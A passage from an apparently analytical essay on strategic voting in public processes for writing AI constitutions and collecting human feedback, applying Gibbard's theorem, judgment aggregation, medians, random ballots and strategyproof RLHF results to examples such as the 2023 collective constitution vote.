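The 2023 process stopped at 95 ideas, so including one statement could keep another off the list. The participant in the earlier example, who supported free speech and mildly favoured friendliness, could therefore gain by voting against friendliness even if her preferences were separable.

*Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) examines procedures in which some combinations of items are impossible. One of its examples has three voters and two items, which could be "cite sources" and "use plain language". The group can adopt at most one item, and only by a unanimous vote. The first voter would like both, but if she can have only one, she prefers sources. The other two want plain language alone. If everyone votes for the available result they like best, plain language gets two votes, sources gets one, and nothing passes.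 If the first voter switches to plain language, it passes, and she prefers that to nothing.

They also prove a general result for voters with additive preferences, a stronger condition than separability. Such a voter gives each principle a positive or negative value and judges a constitution by the total. The proof divides the list of principles into the smallest possible blocks such that no choice in one block restricts the choices in another. If a block has three or more possible results, a strategyproof procedure must let one voter dictate it.

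If any selection of up to k principles from a longer list can win, the whole list forms a single block, because choosing one principle leaves fewer places for the rest. The only strategyproof procedures are then dictatorial. With a limit of 95, the 1991 result no longer holds, even for voters with the simplest preferences.

Prohibiting a single combination can have the same effect. A developer might reasonably decide never to ship memory without deletion, which leaves three possible results for the two principles: neither, deletion alone, or both. Because these three results form one block, any strategyproof rule for choosing among them must make one voter a dictator. The developer's safety rule therefore makes a strategyproof public vote on these two principles impossible.

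A developer that wants a short constitution could avoid a fixed limit by setting a demanding quota and accepting every principle that meets it. In 2023 such a quota might have left few close contests. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as one minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. The median statement scored 0.25, which is a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody abstained. A majority vote would have settled most statements by a wide margin. The limit of 95 ideas instead put the cutoff near the middle of the ranked statements, where a few votes could more easily move a statement across it.

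### Scores that depend on opinion groups

Group-informed consensus, the score used in 2023, multiplies together the levels of agreement in the different opinion groups. For a statement s and a set of groups G,

score(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g in G,

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with s. A statement scores 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Multiplying prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also makes some votes count for more than others.

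Huang and colleagues put the two groups of 2023 at 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants they report.) An average statement received about 139 votes, which would be roughly 90 from the larger group and 50 from the smaller. Suppose 90% of the voters in each group agree with a statement, and then ten more people vote "Disagree". Using the plain share of agreement as the estimate gives these scores:

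| | Larger group | Smaller group | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the hostile votes | 81 of 90 agree | 45 of 50 agree | 0.810 |
| Ten hostile votes in the larger group | 81 of 100 agree | 45 of 50 agree | 0.729 |
| Ten hostile votes in the smaller group | 81 of 90 agree | 45 of 60 agree | 0.675 |

If the cutoff stays at 0.723, as in 2023, the statement still passes after ten extra "Disagree" votes in the larger group but not in the smaller one. In general, h extra "Disagree" votes in a group that has cast n votes multiply the score by n/(n + h), so the same bloc lowers the score more when n is small.

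The score is meant to give extra weight to small groups. This would be fairly harmless if people couldn't choose their group, but the software assigns them to groups according to how they vote. It first places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. According to *Opinion Groups*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, the platform then divides people into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It chooses the number of groups using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how cleanly the groups separate.

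A participant who wants to block a statement therefore has a reason to vote like the smaller group on other statements, so that her disagreement counts in that group. Because her vote on one principle affects the weight of her vote on another, the score isn't one of the strategy-proof procedures that Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou identified, even if all preferences are separable and the list has no length limit. A bloc that voted distinctively enough might even become a third group. If all its members rejected a statement, the bloc would contribute a factor close to zero to the statement's score and could veto it alone.

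This would be difficult. Ten people in a thousand probably couldn't form their own group, and someone imitating the smaller group has to cast votes she doesn't believe in, which may help statements she dislikes. But Polis aims to show participants where they stand relative to the groups, which helps them understand one another and would also help a manipulator check whether the imitation was working.

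### Principles that constrain one another

In the memory example, a voter's preferences connect two principles. Logic can connect them too, especially in a constitution that gives reasons, as Anthropic's has since January 2026. Suppose three people vote on two reasons and a rule, and everyone accepts that the assistant should follow the rule if and only if both reasons hold:

| | Users benefit from specific health advice | The assistant can give it reliably | The assistant should give specific health advice |
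| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Participant 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Participant 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons and a majority rejects the rule that follows from them. Dietrich and List analyse a case with this structure in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), where a university committee decides whether a candidate's teaching and research merit tenure.

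One remedy is to vote only on the reasons and derive the rule from them. Both reasons pass, so the assistant gives specific advice. Participant 3 opposes this and can prevent it by also voting against the second reason, even though she believes it. That reason then fails two to one, and the rule fails with it. The other remedy is to vote only on the rule. Nobody can then gain by misreporting their opinion of the rule, but the constitution has no agreed reasons.

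Dietrich and List prove that the difficulty is general. Their theorem covers ballots on which a chain of implications connects any two propositions, as in this example. Suppose a procedure accepts every consistent set of opinions, always returns a complete and consistent set of verdicts, and can return either verdict on each proposition. If nobody can bring a verdict into line with her own opinion by misreporting, the procedure is a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't cover logically unrelated propositions, which fits the finding that separate votes can be safe.

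Dietrich and List distinguish opportunities for manipulation from incentives to manipulate, and this theorem is about opportunities. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon emissions warm the planet and still want a committee to conclude otherwise, if its verdict determines her taxes. Similarly, Participant 3 gains from her false vote only if she cares about the rule. If she cared only about getting the reasons right, voting on the reasons would be strategyproof. People voting on an AI constitution may care about the rules because they describe what the assistant does, but they may also care about the reasons. A developer trains the model on both, and a false reason could affect its answers to questions that no rule covers. Participant 3 might therefore regret voting that the model's health advice is unreliable.

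For the three propositions above, a supermajority quota of more than two thirds guarantees consistent verdicts and can't be manipulated. With 1,002 voters, accepting a proposition takes at least 669 votes, and so does rejecting it. This solution is only partial, because some propositions get neither and someone else has to settle them.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the analysis to questions with many possible answers, such as how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10. In the problems they consider, three or more issues jointly constrain one another, and no non-manipulable procedure can accept all consistent opinions, return consistent verdicts, treat people equally and treat competing sets of answers equally. Taking the median answer to each question is non-manipulable, but the medians can contradict one another. In their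 example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median GDP is €2,900 billion, but the product of the other two medians is €2,756 billion.

The organisers in 2023 gave up on making the principles consistent and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Their procedure could therefore return contradictory principles without failing, but the public had no vote on how to resolve the contradictions. Huang and colleagues say that such trade-offs will need much more human input in future.

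### Votes that return several winners

A public vote might also produce a shortlist. Participants could rank several drafts, for example, and the company could choose between the leading ones. Gibbard's theorem requires a single outcome, but a later theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz covers procedures that turn rankings of three or more candidates into a set of winners. Any such procedure has at least one of these features:

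- It treats some voters differently from others.
- Some candidate can never win.
- Every voter's first choice is always among the winners.
- An optimist or a pessimist can sometimes gain by misreporting.

An optimist judges a shortlist by the rule on it that she likes best, and a pessimist by the one she likes least. In the earlier vote on medical questions, eight people split evenly between A (decline to answer) and B (give general information), while the ninth preferred C (answer specifically), then B, then A. Suppose the company now shortlists every rule with the most votes. If the ninth voter chooses C, the shortlist is A and B, and if she chooses B, it is B alone. If she is a pessimist, she expects the company to pick A from the shortlist of two, so she votes for B. If she is an optimist, she expects it to pick B, so she has no reason to switch her vote from C to B.

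A procedure could avoid the fourth feature by having the third and shortlisting every draft that anyone ranks first. With a thousand voters, the shortlist might well include every draft, leaving the company to make the real decision.

The 95 ideas of 2023 all went into the constitution, so they weren't a shortlist from which one would be picked. The whole list is a single outcome, and Gibbard's original theorem is the right one for it.

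### When the developer has the last word

The theorem concerns the whole procedure, from the first ballot to the final text, so the game form must include whatever the developer does after the vote. A developer that may adopt any text it likes is a dictator in Gibbard's sense, like the committee chair who can name the winner or abstain. Anthropic has this power over Claude's constitution, and OpenAI has it over its Model Spec. When the developer is a dictator, the theorem does not show whether participants can gain by voting strategically.

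Suppose the company commits to a plan, such as adopting the winning text unless it breaks a published safety policy. The public's ballots alone then determine which text is adopted. If at least three texts can still be adopted and no member of the public is a dictator, at least one voter lacks a dominant strategy, even though the company has the power to overrule everyone.

A company veto can create new reasons to vote strategically if voters don't know how the company plans to use it. Without a veto, when the other eight voters split between B and C, the ninth does best to vote for C, her favourite. But suppose A is the current rule, and the company would veto C and keep A. Voting for C would then get her the rule she likes least, so she should vote for B. To vote well, she has to predict what the company will do as well as how the others will vote.

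A developer that can only veto isn't a dictator, because it can guarantee that the current rule stays but can't guarantee any other outcome. If the developer counts as a player and at least three outcomes are possible, the theorem applies, although the player without a dominant strategy may be the developer. If the developer ignores the vote altogether, only one outcome is possible, so voters gain nothing by voting either honestly or strategically.

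Editing is harder to classify. If editors followed a mechanical rule, their work would be part of the function that turns ballots into a text. Huang and colleagues tried to approximate this with independent editors and minimal rewording, but they admit that merging and rephrasing still left "researcher degrees of freedom". An editor who uses judgment is better modelled as another player, because participants also have to guess how she will read a statement.

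They also considered keeping every statement and using the higher-scoring ones more often in training. With no cutoff, a hostile vote could not exclude a statement. But if one principle's share of the training grows when another's shrinks, the supporter of free speech could still gain by voting against friendliness.

### From the text to the model's behaviour

Participants vote on a text, but most of them presumably care about how the assistant behaves, and nobody can predict exactly how training on a principle will affect that behaviour. This uncertainty doesn't by itself stop the theorem from applying. If the outcomes are texts, the same ballots can still always produce the same text, and a voter can rank the texts by the behaviour she expects from them, even if her expectations are wrong.

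The outcome could even be the trained model. Huang and colleagues trained two models with the same random seeds, which determine a computer's "random" choices, so that only the constitutions would differ. If a developer fixes the seeds in advance, training is in principle deterministic, though no participant could foresee the result. If the developer doesn't fix them, each constitution leads to a lottery over models, and the relevant results are Gibbard's from 1977 on chance.

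Uncertainty about training does affect how people vote. Two participants who want exactly the same assistant may rank two drafts differently because they disagree about which draft would produce it. Someone may also have separable preferences about behaviour but not about texts. She might want an assistant that is both brief and careful, yet suspect that training on both principles would produce one that is neither. The organisers can't tell from her ballot which choices reflect what she wants and which reflect what she expects training to do.

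There is some evidence that the text makes a difference. When Huang and colleagues showed the models principles found only in the public's constitution, the model trained on that constitution tended to agree with them and the other model tended to disagree. A model may still not follow a principle it agrees with.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, leave the text out and treat the finished system as the voting procedure. They write

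f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is a user's request, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i says she wants from the system, and Y is the reply. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students choose a university course. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want it to promote their own agenda. A student asks what to study if he likes video games, and the system has to choose one reply. For any fixed request, f is a social choice function, which means that it selects one option on the basis of everyone's stated preferences.

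In this model, the developer decides what f is, so it isn't one of the n stakeholders. Bachmann and colleagues point out that many AI systems ignore stakeholders or give them no way to state preferences, and call this "an even more extreme form of dictatorship". That fairly describes the developer's power, but the developer isn't a dictator in the sense of Gibbard's theorem, because a dictator there must be one of the players.

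Bachmann and colleagues translate several standards for voting rules into this setting. One of them, participation, requires that nobody gets a worse reply by stating her preferences than by staying silent. They don't translate strategyproofness, but it would be a natural extension. It would require that nobody gets a better reply by misstating her preferences than by stating them honestly. Since real systems are too complex and random for perfect guarantees, Bachmann and colleagues suggest testing many inputs and counting how often a system violates a standard. The same could be done for misreporting, but the test might miss some violations. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) report that a weak computer search can miss profitable lies in auctions run by neural networks. An auction may therefore look safe during training and fail against a better attack.

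In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) doubt that results about elections carry over unchanged to reinforcement learning from human feedback. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In training, the possible answers are endless, and each rater sees a different, tiny sample of them. Training also produces a reward model, a function that scores any answer, including ones no rater has seen, instead of a single winner. Some standards for elections, such as the rule that a majority's first choice should win, therefore have no obvious equivalent.

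Gibbard's theorem holds for any procedure with three or more possible outcomes, provided its other conditions are met, and an entire scoring function can count as one outcome if raters prefer some functions to others. Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the result is a scoring function, but this wouldn't be convincing as a point about the theorem, since neither feature rules it out. An and Du note that common training objectives implicitly work like a Borda count, a method Borda intended only for honest men.

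It is much stronger as a point about influence. A single rater can hardly move a function fitted to many thousands of comparisons, and would struggle to predict where it moved. Dai and Fleisig cite work by Hardt and colleagues on a simpler learning task, in which around 10% of the raters had to coordinate to change the model's output substantially. This is more reassuring for OpenAI's 2025 exercise, where people ranked sample answers, than for Anthropic's 2023 vote, which had a finite list of statements and a sharp cutoff. Ten per cent of that vote's participants would be a hundred people, but in the worked example ten votes in the smaller group were enough to remove a principle that 90% of the other voters supported.

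## Voting rules that make honesty safe, and what they cost

A developer can make honest voting safe for every participant by using one of the exceptions to Gibbard's theorem. It can ask only questions on which people's preferences have a simple structure, or it can let chance decide part of the result. Otherwise, it can choose a rule that voters can manipulate only rarely, with difficulty or for little gain. All of these options have drawbacks, and some of the guarantees are weaker than they sound.

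### Medians on a single scale

Three people rate a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If they answer honestly and the developer takes the average, the reply gets a 5. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the first rater can do better by reporting 0, which pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 she believes is right. If the developer takes the median, she gains nothing by reporting 0, because the median of 0, 6 and 6 is still 6.

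Under the average, the other two can retaliate by each reporting 9. The average of 0, 9 and 9 is 6, and nobody can then get a result she prefers by changing her own rating. This is the same result the median gives, but the developer has collected the ratings 0, 9 and 9 instead of 3, 6 and 6.

Honesty is safe under the median because a voter can't bring the median closer to her favourite point by misreporting that point. If the median lies above her favourite, reporting a different number below the median leaves it unchanged, and reporting a number above it can only raise it, further from what she wants. The same argument works in reverse when the median lies below her favourite. The argument requires single-peaked preferences, but they needn't be symmetrical, so she may mind an assistant that is too strict far more than one that is too lax. For the general result, Conitzer and colleagues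 refer to a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin.

A developer can bias the rule without making it manipulable by adding fixed ballots of its own. Suppose nine people choose a level of caution from 0 to 10, and the developer adds four ballots at 10. The median of the thirteen ballots is the seventh-lowest of the nine real ones, so caution falls to a given level only if at least seven people want it that low or lower. Voters still gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, because the developer's ballots affect each of them just as other voters' ballots would.

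Conitzer and colleagues state the guarantee for a rater whose only goal is to bring the median close to her own rating. In training, however, ratings usually help to decide which reply the model should prefer, and a rater who cares about that choice can then gain by rating dishonestly. Suppose the developer keeps whichever of two replies has the higher median. Two raters give the first reply 5 and 9, and the second reply 4 and 6. A third honestly rates them 7 and 8. The medians are then 7 and 6, so the reply she likes less wins. If she rates the first reply 0 instead, its median falls to 5 and the second reply, which she prefers, wins.

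With two replies, a rater can always safely give 10 to her favourite and 0 to the other, so the rating scale becomes a plain vote. Gibbard's theorem applies when there are three or more replies, and at least one rater then has to guess how the others will rate the replies.

### Several scales at once

Few disputes about an AI system's behaviour fit on one scale. People may agree on how specific the system's health advice should be but disagree on how many warnings it should include.

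In *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces*, Shapiro and Talmon (2026) propose a procedure for such cases. Each member names her favourite point in a space of possible rules. Her gain from a proposal is how much closer it is to her favourite than the current rule is. The procedure scores each proposal by the median of the members' gains and adopts the one with the highest score, if that score is positive. When the space is a line, honesty is a dominant strategy in any single round. Shapiro and Talmon prove that this fails in a plane with ordinary straight-line distances.

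It can fail, for example, when three people are setting specificity (from 0 to 4) and warnings (from 0 to 3). The current rule is (0, 3), which means vague advice with many warnings. The first voter wants (0, 0), the second (4, 0) and the third (4, 3).

| Proposal | First voter's gain | Second voter's gain | Third voter's gain | Median gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
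| (4, 0) | −1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | −2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If everyone is honest, (4, 3) wins, which is the first voter's least favourite result. If she claims that her favourite is (4, 0), that option's median gain rises to 5 and it wins, so she loses 1 instead of 2.

In the full protocol, members first cast sealed votes that they can't change, then make public proposals over several rounds. Shapiro and Talmon prove that under a majority threshold, no misreport weakly dominates sincere voting, meaning that for every lie there is at least one situation in which the voter would have done better to be honest. This is weaker than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to do at least as well as lying in every situation.

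Even plurality voting passes this weaker test. In the earlier vote on medical questions, switching from C to B helped the ninth voter in one case and would have hurt her in the other. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the protocol is any safer than plurality. It also doesn't cover thresholds above a majority, although Shapiro and Talmon conjecture that it extends to them. The unproved case matters most here because their own scheme requires a supermajority to amend a constitution.

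A simpler option is to take the median on each scale separately. In the example, this gives (4, 0). Voters can safely be honest as long as their preferences are separable, which they are when people judge results by straight-line distance. Separate yes-or-no votes on principles work the same way, with scales of only two points.

But separate medians can produce a result that is worse for everyone than another available choice. Suppose three people set the assistant's caution, from 0 to 10, on medical, legal and financial questions. Each wants 10 on a different subject and 0 on the other two. Every median is 0, so the assistant isn't cautious on any subject. That result is a straight-line distance of 10 from each person's favourite. Setting all three scales to 3 would reduce the distance to about 8.2 for everyone.

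The method also fails if people's views on one scale depend on another, as in the earlier example of memory and deletion, or if some combinations are impossible.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Under the random ballot, the organisers draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result, so she should name her favourite. In the medical vote, with four ballots for A, four for B and one for C, the ninth voter gives C a one-in-nine chance of winning. Switching to B would only move that chance from her favourite to her second choice.

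Gibbard gave another example in 1977, a rule that draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. This is also strategyproof, but it can fail to choose an option that everyone likes best. If a thousand people all have the same favourite among ten drafts, that draft appears in the random pair only one time in five.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that combines ranked ballots with chance is a lottery over two types of rules: "unilateral" rules, where a single voter's ballot decides the outcome, and "duple" rules, where only two fixed options can win. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended this result from ranked ballots to game forms with finitely many actions, so a developer can't avoid this limit by redesigning the ballot.

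Many of these lotteries are bad. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, only lotteries over dictators remain. The random ballot is the one that gives each voter the same chance of being the dictator.

Even the random ballot can make everyone worse off than a compromise would. Suppose half the voters want the assistant to decline all medical questions and the other half want it to answer them all as specifically as possible. Everyone thinks giving general information is 90% as good as their favourite and the opposite extreme is worthless. Under the random ballot, each voter can expect 50% of the value of their favourite, while the compromise would guarantee 90%. Gibbard proved that any strategyproof rule that never misses such an improvement is an ordinary dictatorship. He called lotteries of these two types "grossly defective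 as a way of making community decisions."

Chance may be less objectionable in a chatbot than in an election. Conitzer and colleagues note that language models already vary their answers at random, and that doing so might be fairer on controversial questions. A developer could go further and draw a new ballot for each conversation. Each participant would then govern an equal share of conversations, instead of one participant governing them all. But a user could get different treatment on different days, and with 1,000 participants, one conversation in a thousand would follow the most extreme participant's ballot.

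### Honest feedback during training

The same problem arises when people compare a model's replies instead of voting on principles. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) treat these people, called labelers, as voters who care how the finished model behaves. They assume that a labeler's satisfaction with a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features.

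One of their examples has two labelers and two features, say specificity and friendliness. The first labeler values only specificity and the second only friendliness. Reply *a* scores 0.5 on both features, while reply *b* scores 0.75 on specificity and 0 on friendliness. If both labelers are honest, *a* has the higher total satisfaction (1 against 0.75), so the training favours it and the first labeler gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes specificity, the apparent total for *a* falls to 0.5, below *b*'s 0.75, so the training favours *b* and she gets 0.75. The free-speech supporter who voted against friendliness in the 2023 example did much the same.

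Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can manipulate two published methods for learning from people who disagree. Under one of them, a single labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care intensely about a feature that her preferred reply has but that nobody, including her, values.

Preventing all such manipulation can be just as harmful. With k labelers, any strategyproof training method provably achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction. With 1,000 labelers, that is 0.1%.

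The proof treats training as an election. For one prompt with several possible replies, each labeler gives a value of 1 to her first choice, almost 1 to her second and almost nothing to the rest. If labelers can never gain by misreporting, the training method is a strategyproof voting rule on these replies. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it either has a dictator or can choose only between two replies.

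Suppose one of ten labelers is a dictator. Her favourite reply may be worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine, while her close second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then produces a total value of 1 when almost 10 was available. If instead only two replies can win, both may be worth almost nothing to anybody.

Gibbard's 1978 theorem shows that adding chance doesn't help. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten share a close second choice. The random ballot picks one labeler's favourite, with a total value of about 1, although the shared second choice has a total value of almost 10.

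These are deliberately constructed worst cases for strategyproof methods. If the labelers largely agree, the random ballot loses very little. The bound also assumes that one person's satisfaction can be added to another's, which can't be done with ranked ballots.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has three steps:

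1. Estimate the weight each labeler gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, allowing for those margins.
3. Choose the model behaviour that scores best under the least favourable weights within the margins.

The main assumption is that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature whose median weight is positive, and as little as possible of the rest. With perfect data, the method therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, which is why honesty is safe.

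With limited data, estimation errors can make a lie pay. Leaving out logarithmic terms, a labeler's gain is at most proportional to

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours less well. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit.

The method falls short of the best possible result by at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second unless each labeler also makes many more comparisons. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, a participant ranked four answers to each of at most 20 prompts, which yields at most 120 pairwise comparisons. With 1,000 such people, the second term is about 91 even if there is only one feature, so the bound would guarantee nothing useful unless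 the unstated constant were tiny.

The assumptions are also strong. One is that features combine freely, but a reply can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible. The proof also relies on the median weight approaching the average as more labelers join, which isn't generally true when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give warnings a weight of 1 and 40% give them −5. The median is 1 and the average is −1.4, so the method adds warnings however many labelers take part, even though total satisfaction would be higher without them.

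### Limiting what a lie can achieve

If a developer can't rule out manipulation, it might at least choose a rule under which lying achieves little. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, compare lying with the honest alternative of recruiting more voters who share your views. They define a rule's manipulation leverage as the number of extra honest copies of a voter's ballot that is always enough to match her best lie.

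In the medical vote, the ninth voter could get B instead of A by lying. Extra ballots for C can't help B, so to do as well honestly, she would need C to win. A and B have four votes each and C loses ties, so C needs five votes, which would take four more voters who share her preferences. In general, the leverage of plurality voting is half the number of other voters, rounded up. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, the leverage is the number of other voters.

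Under the Borda count with m options, a voter needs only m − 2 extra honest ballots to do at least as well as she could by lying. Suppose she prefers y to x. Her honest ballot gives y at least one point more than x, and no lie can give y more than m − 1 points more. Lying therefore adds at most m − 2 points to y's lead over x, while each extra honest ballot adds at least one. The same argument applies to every option she likes less than y, so m − 2 extra ballots are always enough.

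Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats voters alike and lets every option win in some election can guarantee a lower figure for electorates of every size. By this measure, Borda's "scheme for honest men" is therefore as good as any such rule. They found the proof through repeated exchanges with the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol.

The Borda count does much worse when voters act together. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) asks how often a group of voters could change their ballots and get a result they all prefer, while everyone else votes honestly. In his model, each voter holds a particular reference ranking with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Every standard rule has a threshold value of θ. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always succeed below that threshold and almost never above it, so a rule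 with a lower threshold resists manipulation over a wider range of θ.

| Rule, with five options | Leverage of a lone voter among 1,002 | Coalition threshold for θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | 3 ballots | 0.50 |
| Plurality | 501 ballots | 0.23 |
| Instant runoff | 1,001 ballots | 0 |

The two measures rank these rules in opposite orders. A lone voter can rarely find a useful lie under instant runoff, but if she does, that lie may achieve more than hundreds of honest supporters could. Under the Borda count, each liar moves the scores by only a few points, but those points add up when many people lie.

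Durand's earlier paper, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), explains the result for instant runoff. Suppose that, whichever options remain, option c is the first choice of more voters than the average remaining option. Now suppose a coalition of voters who all prefer d to c wants d to beat c. While d remains, none of their votes count for c, so changing their ballots can't reduce c's support. Option c therefore stays above average, which means it can't come last and can't be eliminated before d.

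Durand tested the thresholds on Netflix film ratings and on ballots from political elections, and the predicted order of the rules largely held in both. In the Netflix data, coalitions could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12% of cases, however many options there were.

A different defect of instant runoff is that a voter can get a worse result when more people vote as she does. Berker and colleagues describe an election with 27 voters and five candidates in which adding a few honest copies of one voter's ballot improves the result for her. Adding several more elects the candidate she likes least, and adding still more gives her a good result again. Neither study covers the agree-or-disagree votes used in 2023, because both are about ranked ballots and Durand explicitly leaves out approval and rating rules.

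A developer might also want the public to rank the principles, to decide which takes priority when two conflict. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that each voter wants the final ranking to disagree with hers on as few pairs as possible. Under this assumption, a voter's own ranking determines her preferences over every possible result, so far fewer preferences are possible than Gibbard allows. With three options, some reasonable rules are strategyproof.

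With more options, an impossibility result applies again. Suppose a rule treats voters alike and puts x above y whenever every voter does. Lederer proves that such a rule can't be strategyproof if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer search established the small cases, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified the full theorem. With the 1,002 participants of 2023, the result would apply to any ranking of five or more principles.

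Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying. He counts the pairs of principles on which the final ranking agrees with her, and compares the count when she lies with the count when she is honest. With ten principles, a lie can multiply the count by at least 35 under the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements. Under the Borda count there is no limit, because an honest voter may get a ranking that disagrees with hers on every pair when a lie would have made it agree on some.

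The best rule he identifies, Minimal Compromise, limits the factor to 8. It ranks options by the worst position any voter gives them. This may be reasonable in a small committee, but with a thousand voters, each of the ten principles will probably come last on somebody's ballot. They then all tie, and the tie-break determines the result.

### Ignorance and computational difficulty

Voters may be honest because they don't know when lying would help them. Suppose the ninth voter in the medical example knows nothing about the other eight and treats every combination of their votes as equally likely. Voting for B is better in the 630 combinations counted earlier, but voting for C, her favourite, is better in 1,540. Her expected result is therefore better if she votes honestly, even if she likes B almost as much as C.

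That protection disappears if she learns, from a poll for example, that hardly anyone else supports C, because she should then vote for B. Conitzer and colleagues accept that uncertainty about other voters or about the rule can weaken the incentive to manipulate, but warn that organisers often can't guarantee that uncertainty. They compare relying on it to protecting a computer system by keeping its design secret. The comparison fits public input processes because organisers have good reasons to publish the scoring rule and to let participants see what others think.

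Computational difficulty may also be a barrier to strategic voting. For many voting rules, finding a successful strategic ballot is NP-hard. A method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

NP-hardness describes only the worst case, however. Some large elections may be too hard for any fast method, but many others could be easy. NP-hardness also offers little protection when there are few options. With five, a voter who knows the other ballots has only 120 rankings to try, and with ten a computer can check all 3.6 million. Berker and colleagues note that shortcuts may still work well in practice. Durand's tests included several rules under which even finding the winner is NP-hard. Under the most difficult rule, his software still determined in about 95% of elections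 with at least five options whether a coalition could succeed. It did so in nearly all such elections under most other rules.

A stronger claim would be that finding a strategic ballot takes exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies each time the problem grows by a fixed amount. Proofs of such claims often rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. A lower bound proved this way is only as well supported as the hypothesis.

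The NP-hardness results don't depend on that hypothesis. They are a barrier as long as P does not equal NP, meaning that no method can quickly solve every problem in NP. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time might not help manipulators in practice, because it could still be far too slow, and translating a voting problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger.

The table below sets out what each approach offers and what it costs.

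| Rule or barrier | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median on one scale | Honesty is dominant | Single-peaked preferences about the rating itself | Fails when ratings decide between replies |
| Separate medians on several scales | Honesty is dominant | Separable preferences, and every combination is possible | Everyone may prefer a different result |
| Shapiro and Talmon's protocol | Off a line, every lie sometimes does worse than honesty | Sealed votes and a majority threshold | Some lies may still pay |
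| Random ballot | Honesty is dominant | Voters accept a lottery | One person decides, and popular compromises can lose |
| Majority vote on a random pair | Honesty is dominant | Voters accept a lottery | Even a unanimous favourite usually loses if there are many options |
| Pessimistic median in training | The possible gain from lying shrinks with more data | Linear rewards, freely combinable features and good coverage | Many comparisons per person, and a mild majority can override an intense minority |
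| Borda count | A lie is worth at most m − 2 honest ballots | Voters act alone | Coalitions can often succeed |
| Instant runoff | Coalitions rarely succeed | One ranking is more common than the rest | A lone lie can be worth n − 1 honest ballots, and extra support can backfire |
| Minimal Compromise | A lie multiplies agreement by at most m − 2 | Voters count pairwise disagreements | One voter can sink any option |
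| Ignorance of others' votes | None in general | Voters can't learn or guess how others will vote | Secrecy about opinions and scoring |
| NP-hardness | Some large cases are hard to manipulate | P does not equal NP | Little protection in small or typical cases |

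## Whether deliberation removes the incentive to misreport

The rules compared so far all start from preferences voters already have. Advocates of deliberation, meaning reasoned discussion before a decision, hope to change those preferences, or at least to make people more willing to state them honestly. The 2023 process offered little deliberation, since participants could read and vote on one another's statements but couldn't argue about them.

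### The case for talking first

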